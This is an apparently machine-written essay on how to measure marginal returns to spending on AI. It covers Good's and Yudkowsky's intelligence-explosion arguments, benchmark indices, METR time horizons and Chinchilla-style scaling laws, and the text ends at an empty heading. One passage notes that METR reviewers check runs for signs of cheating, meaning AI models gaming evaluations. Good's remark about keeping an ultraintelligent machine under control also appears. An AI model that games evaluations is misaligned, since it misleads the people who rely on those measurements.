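# Measuring the marginal returns to investment in AI cognition and their conversion to economic value

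## From spending to value: the chain and its basic terms

Investment in AI cognition is spending on machines that do mental work, such as writing software, answering questions, reading contracts or designing experiments. The return is what that work turns out to be worth. Companies and governments usually decide whether to spend somewhat more, so the figure that matters is the marginal return, the extra value that comes from the last unit of spending. Company accounts don't show this figure. Several steps lie between buying a chip and collecting a customer's payment, and the overall return depends on how much a change in each step changes the next.

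### What the money buys

A company building a better AI system can spend on three things. The first is scale, which means more chips running for longer on more data. The second is better algorithms and architectures, which let the same chips achieve more. (An architecture is the plan for how parts of a neural network pass signals to one another.) The third is research effort, which includes the people who look for those improvements, the AI systems that now help them, and the computers on which both run experiments. Research effort and better algorithms are closely related, but a company can use a published algorithm for free, and it can pay a research team for a year without getting a new one.

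Research takes a large share of the money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. In 2024, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape any publicly available model.

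Scale and algorithms meet in a single quantity. Training compute, T, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Every software improvement has a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match its benefit. If one improvement is worth a threefold rise in compute and another, independent one is worth a doubling, the accumulated gain, A, is six. Effective compute is the product:

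effective compute = A × T

On one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By that measure a run of unchanged size counted for 700 times as much effective compute at the end of the period as at the start. From there the chain runs on:

spending → effective compute → capability → finished work → output → revenue → present value

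Capability is what a system can do, as measured by tests. Finished work includes only results that somebody checks, accepts and uses. Output is what a firm or an economy produces with the help of that work. Revenue is the part of the value that customers pay to the seller, and consumer surplus is the part they keep. Present value is what future income, after running costs, is worth in today's money.

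### Average return, marginal return and present value

Let S stand for spending and V for the value that results. Then

average return = V / S

marginal return = dV / dS

An investor looks at the average to judge a project as a whole and at the marginal return to decide about the next dollar. Elasticity connects the two. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed:

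elasticity ε = (dV / dS) × (S / V)

When V is proportional to a power of S, say S^a, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every level of spending. Rearranging the definition gives

marginal return = elasticity × average return

If a company has spent $10 billion on AI systems worth $100 billion, its average return is $10 per dollar. If the elasticity is 0.2, spending 1 percent more, or $100 million, raises the value by 0.2 percent, or $200 million, so the marginal return is $2 per dollar.

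Returns in this example diminish steeply. If the elasticity stays at 0.2, doubling the budget to $20 billion raises the value only to about $115 billion, rather than the $200 billion the average return would suggest. The second $10 billion still adds about $15 billion of value. The company should stop at a budget of roughly $24 billion, where the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value but the average return is still $5. Neither diminishing returns nor a high average return is therefore enough to determine whether to invest more.

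The marginal return also depends on whose value V measures. If the company collects only a quarter of the value its systems create, its own marginal return in the example is 50 cents on the dollar, so it should cut back, even though society as a whole gains $2 from each further dollar it spends.

Timing complicates the sum further, because the company spends now and earns later. Net present value (NPV) deals with the delay. If an investment costs I today and brings in cash flows CF₁, CF₂ and so on over n years, and if r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the investor marks down future money, then

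NPV = −I + CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Suppose the company spends $10 billion on a model that earns $4 billion a year, after running costs, for three years. The earnings total $12 billion, but at a discount rate of 10% they are worth $9.95 billion today, so the NPV is slightly below zero. A fourth year of earnings at the same rate would raise the NPV to about $2.7 billion. The $100 billion in the earlier example must also be a present value for the comparison with $10 billion of today's money to be meaningful.

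### How the links combine

Researchers measure each link separately because they cannot give two identical laboratories different budgets and compare their profits. To combine the links along a single path, they multiply the elasticities. Suppose that 1% more spending buys 0.8% more effective compute, that 1% more effective compute leads to 0.5% more finished work, and that 1% more finished work leads to 0.5% more value. The elasticity of value to spending is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, as in the example above. A low elasticity at any one link reduces the whole product. Errors multiply too, so three links that are each uncertain by a factor of two can leave the answer uncertain by a factor of eight.

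Capability, the middle link in the chain, has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the elasticity of finished work to compute as long as the analyst uses one scale throughout. For example, replacing a capability score with its square doubles the elasticity of the score to compute and halves the elasticity of finished work to the score, so their product is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about their own scale. A figure for "the elasticity of capability to compute" can be interpreted only if the scale is stated with it.

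When spending affects a result through several paths, their contributions add. For example, a 1% increase in both training compute and A raises effective compute by 2%. A company that divides its budget well would move money between chips and salaries until the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. Cunningham and colleagues show that if this condition holds, and doubling every input doubles research effort, then the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of the research budget. Outsiders are therefore interested in how laboratories split their spending, since they can use the shares to estimate these elasticities. The estimates are correct only if the laboratories have chosen well; otherwise, the shares reflect what managers believe about returns.

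Any of these numbers can change. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two processes that each account for half of the total computing cost, so a 1% efficiency gain in either one lowers the total by 0.5%. After a tenfold efficiency gain in one process, that process makes up one eleventh of the remaining cost, and a further 1% gain there lowers the total by about 0.09%. A product of elasticities is therefore reliable for small changes around current spending, but less reliable for larger ones.

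Feedback loops add further terms. More capable AI systems speed up AI research, which raises A and so capability again. Revenue buys chips, with a similar effect. Suppose that every 1% rise in capability leads, through such a loop, to a further rise of 0.4%. That rise leads to another of 0.16%, and so on, and the total is

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

so the loop turns a 1% gain into one of about 1.67%. To find the strength of a loop, one multiplies the elasticities around it, and where several separate loops return to the same starting point their strengths add. If the figure in place of 0.4 reaches one, the series has no finite sum. The study of returns to machine cognition began with that possibility.

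### Good's argument from cost

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician Irving John Good guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would then cost only a small percentage more. Its owners could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it for a "far more economical and larger machine". Good's guess implies that the marginal return to spending jumps near the human level. He also thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling.

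Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in the form that people still cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was answering an economic objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.

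Good also estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good used this amount as a unit. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, and doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. On those figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The calculation compares total value with total cost and uses no measured return. Good conceded that the value might even be negative.

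He thought the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, and it did not. The step from better designers to an explosion is also less certain than his word "unquestionably" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### Yudkowsky's factor k

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned Good's thesis into a question about rates of return. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks how much further cognitive improvement an AI, or a population of AIs, gets by reinvesting the improvements it already has. Yudkowsky began with a nuclear chain reaction, a simpler process in which reinvestment is easy to count. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago produced the first human-made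 self-sustaining chain reaction. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. As Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose and then settled each time, just as the series above settles at 1.67. At k = 1.0006, the level no longer settled but doubled every two minutes.

The level took as long as two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay in a feedback loop therefore matters as much as its strength. Income spent on new chip factories returns slowly, while an AI that rewrites its own software might benefit almost at once.

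Yudkowsky set out three cases, each with the best argument he knew for it.

With k below one, he expects a "fizzle". Most search problems are exponentially large, so steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power, and cognitive work w yields only about log(w). Reinvesting the yield gives log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908, the second 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In this world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one, and humans remain the cheaper source of thought.

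The case for a k slightly above one rests on economic history. World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades while people kept reinvesting discoveries and resources, and there is no obvious reason for this to change when AIs do the thinking instead of humans. AIs would join an economy of billions of people, no single system would contribute much of the total, and growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

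Yudkowsky favoured a k well above one, for two reasons. He argued that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolutionary time for each large gain in intelligence, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that all the growth that followed agriculture, science and computing came from brains that nobody could enlarge, speed up or redesign, whereas an AI could use its gains to do all three to itself. The evolutionary argument uses elapsed time as a proxy for effort, and Yudkowsky admits that his short version of it is heavily simplified.

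Some historical evidence supports each side. In chess, exponentially more computing power had produced only steady gains in playing strength. Better software had helped far more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while running on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but the speed of its chips had grown faster still. The number of scientific papers had doubled about every 27 years with no obvious acceleration in progress. Yudkowsky treated these curves as facts about different parts of one process, each with its own inputs, and wanted a causal model that would fit them all.

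He also presented the objection of a sceptic, who asks, "Who measures this difficulty of which you speak?" The sceptic says that transistors per chip are observable, whereas "knowledge" and "difficulty" are inventions, so a forecaster should simply extend the transistor curve. Yudkowsky replies that the curve describes human engineers working at human speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, nobody should expect the next generation of chips to take the same eighteen months. This reply shows that a forecast needs the underlying variables, but it does not provide a way to measure them.

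Yudkowsky proposed three steps to meet that request. First, each party to the debate would write down growth curves relating cumulative investment to output, and say which historical observations would rule those curves out. Someone would then build a common model from which all the rival positions could be assembled. The last and most ambitious step was to start with a wide range of possible curves, discard or give less weight to those that fit history badly, and forecast from the rest. Yudkowsky warned against fitting a single best curve, because nobody knew enough to justify one, and he expected a few crude yes-or-no answers at most.

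The paper fitted no curves. It left open how steep self-improvement would be near the human level, and Yudkowsky doubted that any model could predict when the event would happen. He also wanted to compare the value to an AI project of smarter researchers with that of a thousand times as much computing power, but did not expect good data on this. Economists have since defined his k more exactly, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

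## Scales for measuring capability

To test claims like Yudkowsky's against data, researchers need a unit of output. They use prediction loss, benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The same models can show shrinking returns in one unit and growing returns in another.

### Prediction loss and benchmark scores

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its prediction loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Developers can measure loss precisely on both small and large models, so it is useful for planning training runs. But nobody can tell from a fall of 0.1 whether a model can now fix a bug it couldn't fix before. Losses can also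 be compared only between models that predict the same text, split into the same pieces.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. This is easier to interpret, but each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much better than its predecessor. It adds that the later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A laboratory that plots its spending against a single benchmark will tend to find returns that are near zero, then large, then near zero again, even if its models improve steadily.

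A benchmark is saturated once the best models all score near the top of its scale. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the ECI to outlast single benchmarks, using the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that every model has one ability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

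score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above 88%, and a model one unit below 27%. A steeper slope means the questions are closer together in difficulty, so a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

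Benchmarks can be placed on one scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose that models P and Q score 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark, which puts Q two units ahead. Q and a newer model, R, then score 27% and 73% on a hard benchmark, which puts R two units ahead of Q. R must therefore be four units ahead of P, although the two never took the same test. This example assumes that both slopes are 1. In practice the slopes are unknown, so a program searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues fitted 253 unknown numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which do little to link the benchmarks.

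The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. To make the numbers concrete, Epoch AI converts them back into the score a model at each level should get on each benchmark.

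A single ability cannot fully explain models' benchmark results. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions still explained 81% of the variation on average.

In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the scores to narrow it. The result is a probability distribution for each ability, which can be used to calculate, for example, how likely one model is to be more capable than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) lists the gains as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Ho and colleagues had drawn their error bars by shifting one model's ability until the fit became 5% worse,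 so the bars had no defined probability of containing the true value.

The new version has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. On a logistic curve, only infinite ability earns exactly 100%, so Epoch trims perfect scores to slightly less. At a slope of 1, a score trimmed to 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score trimmed to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) found that this choice affects the published index (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

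Ho and colleagues found that the best models at any given time improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public scale, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

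### The time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed more than 800 of their attempts, which lasted 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable times and estimated the length themselves.

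Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for each system:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is a slope and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The formula resembles the ECI's, but here the difficulties come from timing people on the tasks in advance, whereas the ECI infers them from the models' scores. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

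GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system works alone, and a system with that horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on whom METR times. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two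 hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. The growth rate would be biased if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

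The method now lacks enough long tasks. Measuring a system's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes, and the strongest systems complete nearly everything in the old suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

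Adding long tasks is expensive. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. High reliability is even harder to measure. METR (2026) calculates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. A firm that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred therefore cannot use the chart to tell how long a task it can give a model.

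METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

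The scale also may not extend to longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228-task suite without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the linear relationship to continue for longer tasks.

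### Saturation and training to the test

Stitching reduces the problem of saturation but does not remove it. Once the older benchmarks no longer separate the best models, those models' ECI scores depend on a few new, difficult benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overstates these benchmarks' difficulty.

Developers can also raise a score without a matching gain in ability, by training on material that resembles the test or by publishing only flattering results. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' abilities twice using benchmarks created since 2024, once from nine on which leading laboratories had reported results and once from ten on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the usual pace. Random splits of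 the same benchmarks often produced gaps as large. This is reassuring, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

METR's original task suite was easier to game. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of two to four hours came from only six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests, and descriptions of the tasks were public. A developer could have lengthened its model's measured time horizon just by training on such contests. METR has since enlarged the suite. It also keeps some tasks private, and its reviewers examine runs that show signs of cheating.

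Those measures do not help if developers train for a whole type of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The gains are real but may not extend to work that is harder to check. In one such task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI, yet neither met Epoch's standard for employees on real work tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

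### Three models on three scales

Even a perfect set of tests would leave a more important difficulty for measuring returns. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on model A, $200 million on model B and $300 million on model C, and tests rank C above B and B above A. One analyst scores the models 2, 4 and 6. A second prefers the base-2 logarithm of those scores, and a third prefers 2 raised to the power of each score.

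| Scale | A ($100m) | B ($200m) | C ($300m) | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 | 2.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Exponential | 4 | 16 | 64 | 12 | 48 |

On the linear scale, the second extra $100 million brings the same gain as the first, so returns are constant. On the logarithmic scale it brings about half as much, so returns diminish. On the exponential scale it brings four times as much, so returns increase. The models and the spending are the same in all three cases. The elasticity of capability with respect to spending also depends on the scale. At model B it is 1 on the linear scale, 0.72 on the logarithmic scale and 2.8 on the exponential scale.

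Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly linearly with its estimated ability. In their fit, a year's progress of 0.55 units of ability multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The same models over the same years therefore show steady progress when plotted by ability, but exponential growth when plotted by time horizon in hours.

The data cannot settle which scale is right, because an analyst can stretch or squeeze any part of the ability scale and bend the curve to compensate without changing any predicted score. The ECI's intervals, for example, come from the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. On that curve, if the slope is 1, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 units of ability, and raising it from 85% to 95% takes 1.2. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two gains are equal, and it fitted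 the scores just as well. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that AI capability has no good vertical axis, because no existing measure guarantees that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

Many useful conclusions don't need such a guarantee. C outranks B on all three scales, though a different choice of tests might reverse the order. Reaching B's level cost $200 million. If a rival later reaches it for $50 million, the cost has fallen to a quarter on every scale, so it is safe to track the compute needed for a fixed level of capability over time. It is equally safe to track the cost of completing a particular task, since that is measured in dollars and involves no capability scale.

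Forecasts are less safe because they depend on the choice of scale. Suppose each analyst extends the last step in a straight line, on their own scale, to a model D costing $400 million. Converted back into the original points, the forecasts are 8 from the linear scale, 9 from the logarithmic scale and 6.8 from the exponential scale.

Claims that progress has accelerated depend partly on the choice of scale. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, the pace just after the break is twice the pace just before it on any smooth scale. But researchers have to average over months or years on each side, and the ratio of those averages depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found such a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, but their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,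 2026) summarises a METR finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. This finding calls for similar caution because it treats a point gained in 2026 as equal to a point gained in 2024.

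## Returns to scale: more compute and more data

Developers measure how prediction loss changes with scale by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They can then estimate how much a larger training run will lower the loss before paying for it.

### The scaling law

The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted

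L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the prediction loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and A here is unrelated to the accumulated gain in effective compute. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and no model can get below it because some of any text is unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. The sum of these penalties is the reducible loss, the part that more spending can reduce.

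Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training compute T is roughly 6ND. On a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means training it on 1% less text. That lowers the size penalty by about a percent of itself and raises the data penalty by about b percent of itself. The best allocation is where these changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. To multiply both by some factor x below one, the developer must multiply N by x^(−1/a) and D by x^(−1/b), and so T by x^(−(1/a + 1/b)). Turning this round gives

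reducible loss ∝ T^(−ab/(a+b))

With a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, the exponent is 0.18. Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.18), or 66%, of the reducible loss. Each halving of the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.18), or nearly fifty, times as much compute.

These returns assume a balanced split of compute between model size and training data, which developers did not always choose. Before 2022 they mostly followed earlier advice to use ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used about the same training compute but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Under a later refit of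 the law, a balanced run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

### How well the exponents are known

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) published that refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The original exponents fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which had stopped too early. The refit lowers the recommended ratio to about 20 tokens per parameter.

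*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill et al., 2026) fitted the same formula to three newer model families with up to about a billion parameters. One family used the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Another used a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text forward, and the third used a hybrid of the two. All three had lower exponents than Chinchilla.

| Fit | a | b | Compute exponent | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
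|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 30% | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 34% | 49× |
| Merrill and colleagues, transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 | 23% | about 400× |
| Merrill and colleagues, hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 | 23% | about 510× |
| Merrill and colleagues, recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 | 21% | about 940× |

The last column exaggerates the disagreement, because small changes in the exponent change its values a lot. If both of Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents were off by one standard error in the same direction, their 49 would become 40 or 61. Merrill and colleagues' confidence intervals are also wide, and they could not distinguish the exponents of their three families.

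The fits also differ in how much of the loss they treat as reducible. Nobody observes the floor, E, so analysts have to estimate it. An analyst who estimates a lower floor counts more of the loss as reducible, and tends to find that a given increase in compute removes a smaller share of it. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82. For ten times Chinchilla's compute, the original fit predicts that the loss will fall by about 0.07 and the refit predicts 0.05, so the fit with the lower exponent predicts the larger improvement. Combining an exponent from one study with a floor from another gives a meaningless answer.

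A better test is whether a law fitted to small models predicts the loss of large ones. Merrill and colleagues tried theirs on two finished transformers, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The errors were 0.28% and 1.69%, and they describe the predictions as generally strong. But most of the loss is the floor, so a small percentage error in the total can be a large error in the part above the floor. The larger model took about four times the compute, and its loss was 0.15 lower, while the law predicted a difference of 0.11. The extrapolation underestimated the return to the extra compute by about a quarter.

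*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three readings of Hoffmann and colleagues' model sizes differed by up to 15.2%, but that the choice between them barely affected the exponents or the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found a compute exponent of 0.212 even for very small transformers with two layers. All of these fits have diminishing returns, and in each a tenfold increase in compute removes between a fifth and two fifths of the reducible loss.

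### From loss to capability

Merrill and colleagues build on one explanation of why the returns diminish so regularly. In this explanation, predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills whose frequency follows a power law, with a few needed constantly and most needed rarely. A model learns the common skills first. With a larger budget it learns many more, but each matters for fewer tokens, so the average loss falls by less. If this is right, loss weights a skill by how often it is needed to predict text, while a customer may care far more about a rare one, such as finding the error in a long proof.

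Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues regress models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the natural logarithm of their training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so each doubling of compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and each tenfold increase with about 15. The relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute. One more point takes about 17% more compute. At a constant price of compute, that is about $17 million for a developer whose training run costs $100 million and $170 million for one whose run costs $1 billion. The marginal return in points per dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the run.

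The slope probably overstates the effect of compute alone. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a simple regression attributes both effects to compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found a similar pattern on single benchmarks. Ten times the compute was associated with scores about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 17 points higher on difficult mathematics problems, but recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperformed older ones.

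Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, each with a single training recipe. On their own scale, capability rose by 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 units per e-fold of compute. One of their units equals roughly 24 ECI points, judging by the two models that anchor the public index. Their average slope is therefore about 4 ECI points per e-fold, or 9 per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15. This estimate uses only twelve models, and it may be too low if the larger models in a generation were not also trained on proportionally more text.

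The pace of progress also suggests a slope below 6.5 points per e-fold of compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that slope, compute growth alone should have added 9 or 10 points a year. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length, gained only 6 points a year. The comparison is loose, because compute may have grown more slowly for these models.

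Missing data makes this hard to settle. Epoch AI's staff explain that compute figures are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, and that their own testing of small models is patchy. The regression is therefore least informative about the models that most interest investors. It also assumes that better algorithms help training runs of every size equally, but some innovations help large runs more.

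Time horizons are a third way to measure these returns. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is ability on their scale. Multiplying 3.69 by their average slope of 0.168 gives an elasticity of time horizon to training compute of 0.62, so ten times the compute would make the horizon about four times as long. The steeper slope from Cunningham and colleagues implies an elasticity of about 1, so the horizon would grow roughly in proportion to compute, without diminishing returns. Both figures are based on models from 2025 and earlier.

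### Smaller models and longer reasoning

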